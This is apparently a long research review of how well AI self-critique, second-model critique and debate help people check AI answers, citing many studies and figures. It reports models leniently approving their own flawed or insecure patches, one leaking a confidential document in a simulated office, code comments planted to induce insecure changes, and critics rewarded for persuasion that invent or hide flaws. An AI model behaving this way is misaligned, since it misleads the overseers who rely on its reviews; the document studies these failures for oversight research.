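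For a reader who doesn't check, reaffirmation is a sound sign only if right answers survive the model's critique much more often than wrong ones do. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right. If *a* is the share of right answers that the model reaffirms, and *b* is the share of wrong ones, then:

share of reaffirmed answers that are right = 0.8*a* / (0.8*a* + 0.2*b*)

Suppose a model's answers are right 80% of the time before it critiques them. If it then reaffirms 95% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, 93% of the answers it reaffirms are right, which is useful information for the reader. If it reaffirms 90% of its wrong answers instead, only 81% of the reaffirmed answers are right, so the reader has learned almost nothing from a critique that may look just as thorough.

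A builder who admits a flaw is convincing partly because the admission could lose the builder money. A model instructed to criticise every answer loses nothing by mentioning a weakness, and it may mention one that is easy to dismiss while leaving out the one that matters. Developers can test the model on questions with known answers to measure how often it stands by right and wrong answers after critiquing them. Without those figures, a checker who can't verify the reply has little reason to trust a reaffirmed answer more than one with no critique.

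## Can a model find the flaws in its own answer?

A critique can help a checker catch an error only if it mentions the error. Otherwise it may just reassure them. The case for self-critique depends on how often models find their own mistakes, which varies a good deal with how developers set up the review.

### Producing, telling and saying

A model needs separate abilities to produce an answer, detect that an answer has a flaw, and describe the flaw. People checking an answer mostly need the description, because "this is probably wrong" doesn't tell them what to look up.

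Saunders and colleagues compared the three by turning each into a way of choosing between two answers that a model had written to the same question:

- **Producing:** take either answer, which gives the model's average quality.
- **Telling:** keep the answer that the model rates as less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Saying:** have the model criticise both answers, let a person judge whether each critique is valid and how serious it is, and keep the answer with the less serious problem.

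If choosing answers by a model's ratings works better than choosing them by its critiques, the ratings contain information about flaws that the critiques leave out. This happened with summaries. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to point out. But their ratings also improved, so the gap between ratings and critiques was about the same at every model size.

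Among tasks with definite right answers, models were better at telling whether an answer was flawed than at saying what the flaw was on 3-SAT logic puzzles, but the reverse was true on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions. For most of these tasks, the difference may have been shrinking as models grew.

The gap is an imperfect measure of what a model leaves unsaid. A person discards the invalid critiques, so the model can guess at flaws without penalty, which can narrow the gap. Saunders and colleagues also suggest that a model might recognise the writing style of a labeler whose answers are often flawed and mark an answer down without spotting anything wrong with it, which would widen the gap. Their models had learned only by imitating people's critiques, so the size of the gap in 2022 is little evidence about models today.

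### How much models have improved

Early attempts at self-correction mostly failed. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that language models couldn't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make their answers worse, according to *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026). Tsui later tested 14 open-source models that didn't reason at length before answering. They often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the identical error when it came from outside. This "blind spot" had an average rate of 64.5%.

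Reasoning has since made models much better at checking. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) gave two open-weight Qwen models maths solutions that people had confirmed were correct. The models reported errors in 18.5% and 23.2% of them without reasoning, and both figures fell to about 6% with it.

A model can also catch most errors by rejecting nearly every solution. Ministral, a smaller model in the same study, marked 97% of the flawed solutions wrong, but also 69% of the correct ones. In one case, it accepted that 5 trees × 6 lemons a year × 10 years makes 300, then marked the step "logically inconsistent" because of the units.

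### The same answer in a different place

A model can judge an answer differently when the answer is presented as its own earlier work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in *Self-Attribution Bias*. In one task, a model wrote a patch for a bug in real software, then rated how likely the patch was to be correct. The software's own tests showed whether it was.

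The researchers had the model rate its own patch in three settings: in the same reply as the patch, in reply to a follow-up question, and in a new conversation where the patch appeared as one supplied by the user. They measured how well the ratings separated patches that passed the tests from those that failed. A score of 1 means every passing patch got a higher rating than every failing one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

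| Where the model saw its own patch | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|
| New conversation, no sign of who wrote it | 0.99 |
| Follow-up question in the same conversation | 0.92 |
| Same reply | 0.89 |

In the new conversation, the model would rate a failing patch above a passing one in about 1 of 100 random pairs. When it rated the patch in the same reply, this rose to about 11 in 100. Its ratings increased more for failing patches than for passing ones, so it was more lenient on the patches a checker most needs to be warned about.

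The effect was more alarming in safety tests. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in code that were made to look like maintainers' notes and asked for insecure changes. They kept the cases in which the model had complied, then asked it whether to approve the resulting patch. In one setting, the model was five times more likely to approve the patch when it appeared as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after it had leaked the document. Equally large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

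Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch usually moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The rating changed more when the model found the patch among its own earlier replies, though on coding tasks this effect often vanished if another model had written the patch. More reasoning didn't consistently help. A developer who tests a critic on stock examples could therefore see a separation of 0.99 and miss the problem.

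This leniency is different from a taste for one's own style. A chart posted with *Self-Attribution Bias* on the forum LessWrong shows that, without any cue to who wrote the code, models were hardly more lenient towards their own code than towards other models' code. Other evidence on self-preference depends on the model and the task:

- In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of AI judges that rate the psychological safety of chatbots, Gemini gave its own replies an average of 4.14, and two other judges gave the same replies 3.16. GPT-5 and Claude were about 0.12 points harsher on their own replies than the other judges were.
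- Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found little or no favouritism when four models revised text to meet instructions that can be verified.

Developers can avoid relying on a model's opinion of its own work by having someone else judge its critiques. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), Wang, Spinde and colleagues argue that whoever writes a critique shouldn't also decide how much it counts. They tried this on one borderline conference submission. Four people assessed a critique by ChatGPT-5.1, which separately assessed the human reviews. All four found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, but a trial on one submission can't show whether the procedure catches more errors.

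### After a repair

Developers often run critique in a loop: a model finds a fault, fixes it and moves on to the next item. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that this history makes a model more lenient on the next item, even when the two items are unrelated. They had each model check a maths solution and then respond to a request to repair it. The model then checked a solution to a different problem with that exchange still in the conversation. The solutions came from a public collection, so the models weren't strictly critiquing their own work.

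| Model | Correct solutions called wrong: before → after | Flawed solutions called wrong: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% → 15.7% | 90.8% → 90.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 23.2% → 19.7% | 90.1% → 88.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% → 62.6% | 96.9% → 95.7% |

An unrelated earlier exchange of the same length didn't have this effect. Compared with that control, false alarms fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across all three models and five wordings of the instructions. The models were more reluctant to object, but not measurably better at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

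Here the change was mostly welcome, because one of the researchers examined 50 of Ministral's false alarms by hand and found that 41 were simply wrong. The same change would be harmful in a critic that already objected too rarely. It could also mislead a developer who counts objections, since a falling count would look like better work even if the quality hadn't changed. The effect isn't universal. The researchers had screened out two Gemma models whose judgements barely responded to changes in wording, and one of them raised more false alarms after a repair.

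### A fresh session and a second model

Song tested whether a new session helps a model find specific errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, then planted five errors in each. Reviewers had to list whatever was wrong. Song later added reviewers from OpenAI and Google in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026).

The table gives average results for a single review. F1 combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that matched a planted one. It reaches 100% only if a review lists every planted error and nothing else.

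| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reports matching a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Claude, second review in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

A review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session, but not a first review. Song originally reported that it beat both, but the claim about first reviews no longer held once one run was excluded. In that run, 92% of the reported findings also appeared word for word in the script that had written the results file.

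That seems to conflict with the large effect Khullar and colleagues found, but the tasks differed. Song's reviewers had to list faults, which leaves less room for leniency than asking for a rating. The planted errors also weren't in Claude's original text, so Claude had never committed itself to them. A real mistake may come from a false belief that the model still holds when it reviews its answer, and planted errors can't test for that.

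GPT-5.4 did best on average, but its lead over a fresh session of Claude wasn't statistically significant. The two models were more useful together, because they found partly different errors. In one pair of reviews, Claude matched 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 matched 64, with 35 in common:

56 + 64 − 35 = 85, or 56.7%

Two fresh-session reviews by Claude matched 42.7%. Other runs gave 45% to 57% for the mixed pairs and 30% to 43% for the Claude pairs, so the headline figure is favourable. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from adding a stronger reviewer, regardless of which company made it.

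Even together, Claude and GPT-5.4 missed 65 planted errors. The true figure is uncertain because a program matched each report to the planted errors by location and keywords, and it may have undercounted the errors found by reviews written in English. It also marked reports of real but unplanted errors as false. Both models' successors would probably find more.

The two models tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been independent, a reviewer that catches 37.3% of errors and one that catches 42.7% would together have found about 64%, or 96 errors instead of 85. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports strong overlap on 84 items where a specialised scoring model was confidently wrong. Language-model judges repeated its wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if their errors had been unrelated. Human raters also disagreed on some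 of those items. Still, two models' approval of the same answer can be much weaker evidence than two independent opinions.

A second model also raises false alarms. Song attributed 9.4% of the other models' false reports to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and most of those claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist. A checker may have trouble dismissing such a claim about a recently released tool.

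Using a different model doesn't guarantee a careful reading either. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in conference papers and had two older open-weight models review the papers. The models caught 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when prompted to check the paper's numbers and figures against its claims. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures the models had never received.

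### Critics trained to persuade

Training can make a critic worse if it rewards convincing a judge rather than finding real flaws. Developers may resort to this on hard questions, where they often don't know which flaws are real.

In a hypothetical example, a critic reviews 100 answers, 20 of which have a flaw it can find. It earns a point whenever the judge accepts its objection, and the judge accepts every real flaw and a quarter of the invented ones. A critic that reports only real flaws earns 20 points. One that also invents a flaw in each of the other 80 answers earns 40, so training would favour inventing flaws.

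Taking away a point for each rejected objection fixes this at first. The inventive critic gains 20 points for the invented flaws the judge accepts and loses 60 for those the judge rejects. With its 20 points for real flaws, it ends on −20. But training can also make its invented flaws more convincing. Once the judge accepts 60% of them, the critic gains 48 points and loses 32, so it ends on 36. The penalty works only while the judge rejects more than half of the invented flaws.

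Self-critique can also hide flaws. If developers reward a model when the checker accepts its answer, the model gets the most reward by criticizing something harmless and leaving out the real flaw.

Debate is supposed to prevent this by giving an opponent a reason to expose false claims. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small Llama model to argue over questions about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. They rewarded each speech by how confident the judge was expected to be in the speaker's side at the end of the debate. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after the debaters were trained.

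The researchers trained other copies of the model as consultants, which argued for one assigned answer without an opponent. That answer was wrong half the time. The judge didn't become more accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, had agreed with even an untrained consultant 72% of the time before the researchers retrained it to be harder to fool.

More recent evidence on debate is mixed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved coding or logic problems and criticised the solutions, while a weaker model judged whether the solutions were right. The critic could agree with a solution, so an objection was some evidence of a flaw.

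The judge's verdicts improved in three of five model pairings when it was given the critic's argument as well as the solver's defence, rather than the defence alone. Macro-F1, which averages F1 for right and wrong answers, rose by 14 to 16 points with the main prompts. Most of the improvement came from one opening critique, and further rebuttals added no measurable benefit. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

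The critic made no significant difference in the other two pairings. There it was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the solution much less often when it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues didn't train any of these models to win debates, so the gains don't show that a critic trained to win would stay honest.

### Choosing between self-critique and second-model critique

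Self-attribution bias is a reason to move self-critique into a new conversation, which is cheaper than using another company's model. Khullar and colleagues note that developers may prefer a follow-up question because it saves computation, but the ratings are worse. Song's results indicate that asking for another review in the old session isn't a good substitute for a new conversation.

Switching to a second model wouldn't by itself solve the problem Mazaheri and Mazaheri found, because that model would build up the same kind of history as it made repairs. Developers can instead clear the conversation after each repair, or run checking and repairing in separate sessions.

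A second model is most useful when it is about as capable as the model that wrote the answer and has different knowledge. In Song's data, a fresh session of Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code, while GPT-5.4 was well ahead on documents. The lightweight Gemini model had no clear advantage over self-critique. Using both self-critique and a second model makes sense when a missed error would be serious and the checker has time to review the extra false alarms.

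Self-critique also has an advantage that may grow, because a self-critic improves whenever the author does, as it did in OpenAI's 2022 study. A second model that developers leave unchanged may fall behind the author it checks. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared failed patches for the same coding tasks and found that three AI judges wrongly approved more of them when a stronger agent had written them, though the reason is unclear. But a self-critic may share the author's false beliefs because they are the same model, and neither kind of critic is safe if its training rewards persuasion.

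An answer can pass review under any of these arrangements and still be wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 answers each contain one error, and the critics never raise a false alarm. If a single fresh-session review finds 27% of the errors, as in Song's experiment, about 15% of the answers that pass are still wrong. With the mixed pair of reviewers at its best, that falls to about 10%. This is about half the original error rate, but a checker who accepted every answer that passed would still accept nearly nine of the 20 errors.

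## Do people tell right answers from wrong ones better when shown both sides?

Showing people both sides helps only if they can tell a real objection from an empty one. When a critic finds an error, the person checking the answer has to take the objection seriously. But a model can write equally fluent objections to a right answer, and the checker has to dismiss those.

### The same answers with five kinds of support

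The most direct test is the exam-problem experiment that Palod and colleagues ran at Arizona State University. Each participant judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers to problems in maths, physics and chemistry, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct verdict. One group of 25 saw only the problem and the answer. Four more groups of 25 also saw one of the following:

- the reasoning trace, which is the long text the model generates on the way to its answer
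- a summary of the trace, similar to what the large AI companies show their users
- an explanation of up to 250 words arguing that the answer was right
- a two-sided explanation, with up to 250 words for the answer and up to 250 against it

Palod and colleagues published each group's accuracy and its recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. Half the answers were right, so accuracy is simply the average of recall and the catch rate. That gives:

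catch rate = 2 × accuracy − recall

For the two-sided explanation, this is 2 × 60.4 − 67.7 = 53.1%. The table gives the results for all five groups. The last column is d′, which measures how well people separate right answers from wrong ones and is calculated from the acceptance and catch columns.

| What people saw with the problem | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Catch rate | Misplaced trust | d′ |
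|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.8% | 60.9% | 46.7% | 47.3% | 0.19 |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 44.8% | 41.9% | 0.58 |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 64.6% | 47.8% | 43.6% | 0.32 |
| Supporting explanation | 58.3% | 75.0% | 41.6% | 43.9% | 0.46 |
| Two-sided explanation | 60.4% | 67.7% | 53.1% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues also report how often people accepted wrong answers. The catch rates calculated from those figures are within about one percentage point of the ones here.

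People who read the two-sided explanation caught the most errors and had the least misplaced trust. The supporting explanation made people accept more right answers but also more wrong ones, so they caught about 42% of errors instead of 47%.

### How much the result can bear

Each group had 25 people, so each accuracy figure is based on about 200 verdicts and each catch rate on about 100. The two-sided explanation's lead over the answer alone is about 1.3 standard errors for accuracy and a little under one for the catch rate. Chance often produces differences of that size. The uncertainty is larger than these standard errors suggest, because each person gave eight verdicts, and someone who distrusts AI will tend to reject all eight answers. An experiment would need roughly 240 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in catch rates this small.

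The choice of problems adds to the doubt. Four of the eight problems were the same for everybody, and two of those four came with wrong answers, so half the evidence about catching errors comes from two problems. If the model happened to write a good objection to one of those wrong answers, everyone in the two-sided group benefited.

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't show that it was the only one that helped. Misplaced trust was lower in all four groups given an explanation than in the group given none. People who read the raw reasoning trace were exactly as accurate as people who read both sides, and their d′, which measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was slightly higher. People who read both sides were more inclined to reject answers, with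 a criterion (c) of 0.19, compared with 0.42 for those who read the trace.

Whether that is an advantage depends on how often the model is right. If these rates held for a model that is right 80% of the time, people reading both sides would catch 1.7 more errors per 100 answers than people reading the trace, but would also reject 6.6 more right answers. The two-sided explanation would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about four times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

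The two-sided text could also be twice as long as the supporting explanation, so some of its effect may have come from the extra mathematics. The reasons came from a different model than the answer did, so this was a test of critique by a second model. A model might be more lenient when writing reasons against its own answer, as Khullar and colleagues found when models rated their own patches.

Before each verdict, participants said whether they could solve the problem, and the explanations seem to have affected them differently depending on what they said:

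- Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was 80% with the answer alone and 61.5% with both sides.
- Among people who thought they might solve it with more time, it was 47.4% with the answer alone and 64% with both sides.
- Among people who couldn't solve it, it was 46.7% with the answer alone, 56.7% with both sides and 58.9% with the trace.

These subgroups are small, and the drop among people who knew the answer may be due to chance. But a list of possible mistakes would plausibly help most when readers can follow it and haven't already made up their minds.

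People weren't good judges of which explanations helped them. They called the supporting explanation helpful 83% of the time, more than any other, although people who read it caught the fewest errors. When they called a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. A confusing trace was apparently a useful warning, since most of the answers that came with one were wrong.

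### The first debates, between people

A two-sided explanation comes from one writer with no stake in either side, whereas in a debate each side has an advocate who wants to win. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They assumed that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

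The first tests with difficult reading were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the debaters were freelance writers. They read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argued for one of two answers to a question, using short quotations as support. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, even if it was wrong.

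One question was about what showed that a space pilot called Si was humble. The right answer was that he didn't realise people in a fashionable bar would treat him as a celebrity. The wrong one was his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer who had to defend the wrong answer quoted real lines from the story in which Si cares little for gold watches or a high standard of living. A judge who checked those quotations would have found them accurate, even though they supported the wrong answer.

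The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story, too little time to read it. They were most accurate when they had the quotations without the arguments, and least accurate when they had only the story. Judges who said in a later survey that they had read the quotations had done better than those who hadn't, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. A quarter said they mistrusted the arguments.

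Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither writer had answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they added replies, gave judges up to five minutes per judgement and kept only the better half of the judges from a trial round. Judges who saw only quotations chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. Judges who also read the arguments and replies were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. The gap in wrong answers disappeared when the researchers changed the pay so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75% sure. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

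The comparison groups in these experiments already had the best quotations from both sides, so the experiments measured only what arguments add to well-chosen evidence. Adding arguments made no measurable difference for people reading short stories in a hurry.

### Debate compared with consultancy

Later experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, the one-sided setup that Arnesen and colleagues also used. The consultant's assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant is right half the time.

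In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. The drop after consultancy was largest among people who began with mainstream views, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 507 people in five experiments. They chose topics on which people would have weaker opinions, such as mirror molecules, exascale computers and supersonic aircraft. The main comparison was between 92 people who read a debate and 80 who questioned a consultant. Claude Opus 4.5 played every debater and consultant.

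Each participant chose between a true statement and a false one, read three rounds of debate with at most 100 words per turn, and chose again. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government funded some exploratory research and gave up when supersonic flight proved unworkable. The debater for the true statement pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976.

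Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debates, a statistically significant gain. After the consultancies, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Began with the true statement | 38 | 41 |
| Of these, switched to the false one | 4 | 18 |
| Began with the false statement | 54 | 39 |
| Of these, switched to the true one | 19 | 16 |
| Average confidence, before → after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

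People who questioned a consultant gave up true and false statements at nearly the same rate (44% and 41%), as we would expect if they often followed the consultant whichever way it argued. They also became much more confident. People who read a debate gave up a false statement more than three times as often as a true one (35% compared with 11%). This is the best evidence so far that people can tell right answers from wrong ones when they see both sides.

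The evidence is still modest. People ended up choosing the false statement 42% of the time, not much better than chance. Their initial accuracy was below 50% because the researchers had written plausible false statements and recruited about equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about each subject. The debate group also happened to start ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The gap between the two groups' final scores, about nine points, is only 1.2 standard errors.

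The debaters for the false statements also had an unusual handicap. Carro and colleagues required them to keep to a false general position, which in the aviation debates meant denying that anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. An opponent can answer that by naming Concorde. Most wrong answers from a model are only slightly wrong, and the model can defend them without denying a well-known fact.

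People who were more confident after a debate were somewhat more likely to be right. Among those who had read a debate on their own statement, including those who later discussed it, 61.3% chose the true statement. Among those who were at least 75% confident, 74% did. An organisation could accept only confident verdicts and refer the other cases to someone else, but it would have to refer well over half of all cases.

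Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of three people who had read the same debate. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident people raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Discussing a debate in small groups didn't improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence rose by five points.

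Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was just short of statistical significance. Gemma 3, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge doesn't have. The larger models had probably learned most of these facts in training.

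### When the model is usually right

A consultant lies half the time, so the person judging it has no reason to expect the truth. But someone checking a model's answers knows the model is usually right, and would score well by agreeing every time.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with 192 people and an early OpenAI model. Each participant answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model had already answered the questions and got exactly three of each person's four right, but participants knew only that it was usually right. They answered each question themselves, talked to the model for as long as they liked and then answered again. Half of them first read two arguments written by the model, one for each option.

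People who had read the arguments gave the right final answer 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who hadn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant in Recchia and colleagues' planned tests. Neither group beat the model, which would have scored 75% by itself.

In an unplanned analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate than people who hadn't on the questions the model got wrong. These made up a quarter of the questions, so a four-point difference overall would amount to 16 points on them if it came entirely from that group. The arguments also made people move less towards the model's answer after talking to it. There was no matching loss on the questions the model got right, but because the analysis was unplanned, the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

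Overall accuracy can hide a benefit as well as a loss. If a model makes few mistakes, even a large improvement in catching them barely changes the overall score. But people who read the arguments also gave probabilities that were a worse guide to whether they were right. Recchia and colleagues think this is because people who hadn't read them trusted the model more, and the model was usually right.

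People missed most of the errors. Each of the 192 people had one question that the model had initially gotten wrong, and 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed contradictions in the model's answers or worked out the right answer by asking in several different ways. People would find fewer contradictions in a more consistent model.

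In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers more time and better tools. Each freelancer answered 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Everyone read GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time, and its reasons for them. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer. For a Lojban translation of "I could do nothing but cry", the first question was what exactly "klaku" means.

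The lists didn't help. People with them were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, and the two groups didn't differ significantly on the answers GPT-4 had got wrong. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a layperson. Ten other people who did the same research without any AI were right 73% of the time.

Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who confirms some of them may feel surer of the conclusion. The list of questions showed people where to look but didn't give them a rival answer.

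### What separates the gains from the null results

Readers gain most when the arguments give them information they couldn't otherwise get. Elasky and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments with stories, note that debate could beat consultancy when the judge couldn't read the story, but that its advantage shrank when the judge could. In a debate, each side has a reason to quote passages the other would rather omit. A lone consultant has no opponent to do this, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' mistakes in human consultancies came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

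The same explanation fits the results from Parrish and colleagues, whose judges already had the quotations, and from Carro and colleagues, whose readers learned about Concorde. It may also explain why two-sided explanations made so little difference on the exam problems. The whole problem was on the screen from the start, so the explanation could not reveal hidden facts and could only point to a step that the reader might then check.

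Replies seem to matter less than Parrish and colleagues hoped. Adding them to the story debates made no difference, and rebuttals made no difference to the AI judges that Elasky and colleagues tested. Carro and colleagues found a gain with three rounds, but they didn't test one round on its own, so their readers may have learned all they needed from the first.

People's prior beliefs affect how much their accuracy can change. In the debates on technology, people who began with a false general belief went from 20% to 44% correct, and people who began with a true one went from 62% to 70%. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own, and people who start at 20% have little room to do worse. A checker who has seen the model's answer and expects it to be right starts with a belief that is usually correct. Arguments for the other answer have to overcome that belief in the few cases where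 it is wrong. The unplanned result from Recchia and colleagues is encouraging because accuracy improved in those cases.

In the debate experiments, one of the two answers was always right and somebody always argued for it. A developer can't guarantee either condition. In the German experiments on choosing a pilot, groups did far better when one member already favoured the best candidate, and judges of these debates always had that advantage. When a model gives a wrong answer to a real question, its critic may not know the right one. The alternative it offers may even be worse than the model's mistake, as it was in the contrastive explanations that Buçinca and colleagues tested.

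Debate can look better than it is, depending on what it is compared with. Making a consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time is useful for testing whether people can resist persuasion, but few checkers work with an assistant that is wrong that often. A fairer comparison is with a model that argues for its own answer. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges had done better with any oversight method than with a modern frontier model arguing this way.

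### The missing opponent

An opponent has to commit to a specific claim. The reasons given against the model's answer to the integral, π²/4 − 2, only listed places where a solver might make a mistake, without identifying an actual mistake.

Suppose a second model had to defend another of the options, π²/4 + 2, in a debate. It would need to claim that one step, the integral of x sin x from 0 to π/2, comes to −1 instead of 1. The first model could reply that x sin x is never negative between those limits, so the area under its curve can't be negative. Many high-school graduates could follow that reply without being able to solve the problem. The reader would then have a specific claim to reject instead of an empty warning. If the model's answer had been π²/4 + 2, the same exchange would have exposed the error.

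This invented exchange makes replies look more useful than the experiments have found them. Perhaps replies matter mainly when an objection is hard to judge by itself, as it is for students facing a difficult integral. None of the experiments with human judges has tested debate on problems like these.

Rewarding debaters for winning isn't enough to make a debate informative. The writers in the story debates earned bonuses for winning, but their arguments still didn't help. In the version with replies, they earned more for winning with a wrong answer, because that was harder. A reward for winning makes both sides more persuasive, and it favours the truth only if true claims are easier to defend to that judge. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, training debaters against each other made an AI judge somewhat more accurate, but that judge depended on the debaters for access to the text.

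A self-critique usually has no opponent, so nobody challenges a vague objection or supplies a missing one. The reader can't infer much from a weak list of objections, because a model may write the same list whether the answer is correct or the model has missed an error. A developer can get closer to a debate by asking a separate model to name the best rival answer and defend it. If that model can't produce a plausible rival, the failure is some evidence for the original answer, provided the developer has measured how often the model fails when the original answer is wrong.

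## Do people check less when a machine helps them check?

People who get help with checking may stop looking for errors that the help doesn't point out. The developers who started from GPT-4's code reviews, for example, mostly kept to the lines it had commented on. If help narrows the search, even a good critic may help people catch few extra errors, and a poor one may leave them catching fewer than they would alone. Most of the evidence on this comes from suggested answers and explanations rather than critiques.

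### Suggested answers and half-finished tasks

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help on 3,957 questions and collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters. Some questions asked whether a trading agent had deceived its manager or whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe task. Others tested reasoning or factual knowledge.

For one kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three answers, with a short reason for each. The screen listed the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence so that raters would have to weigh the reasons. For the other kind, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, filled in those it answered consistently when asked several times, and left the rest to the rater.

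The table shows how often the most common answer among three raters was correct, both overall and separately for questions that the same model got right or wrong by itself. Accuracy on the questions the model got wrong roughly measures how often raters catch its errors, although they gave their own answers instead of accepting or rejecting a proposed one.

| Kind of help | Accuracy overall, unaided → aided | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong, unaided → aided |
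|---|---|---|---|
| Three suggested answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | Up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Partly completed subtasks | 62.5% → 64.5% | Up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Sonnet alone got about 35 of every 100 questions wrong. Unaided raters answered roughly 13 of those 35 correctly, while raters who saw suggested answers got only 7 right. The suggestions helped raters get about five more of the other 65 questions right, so the overall score hardly changed.

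Raters usually did not choose the correct answer even when it was on the screen. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one 11% of the time on a test of deceptive replies and 16% of the time on a test of which reply a user had preferred.

In one case, a user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders matched their own demographic group, and the chatbot answered as if the user were male. When the user then asked what their gender was, it replied that it had no information about that. All three unaided raters judged this reply deceptive. Sonnet offered both verdicts, but it argued firmly for "not deceptive" and introduced "deceptive", the right verdict, with "one could argue". Two of the three aided raters chose "not deceptive".

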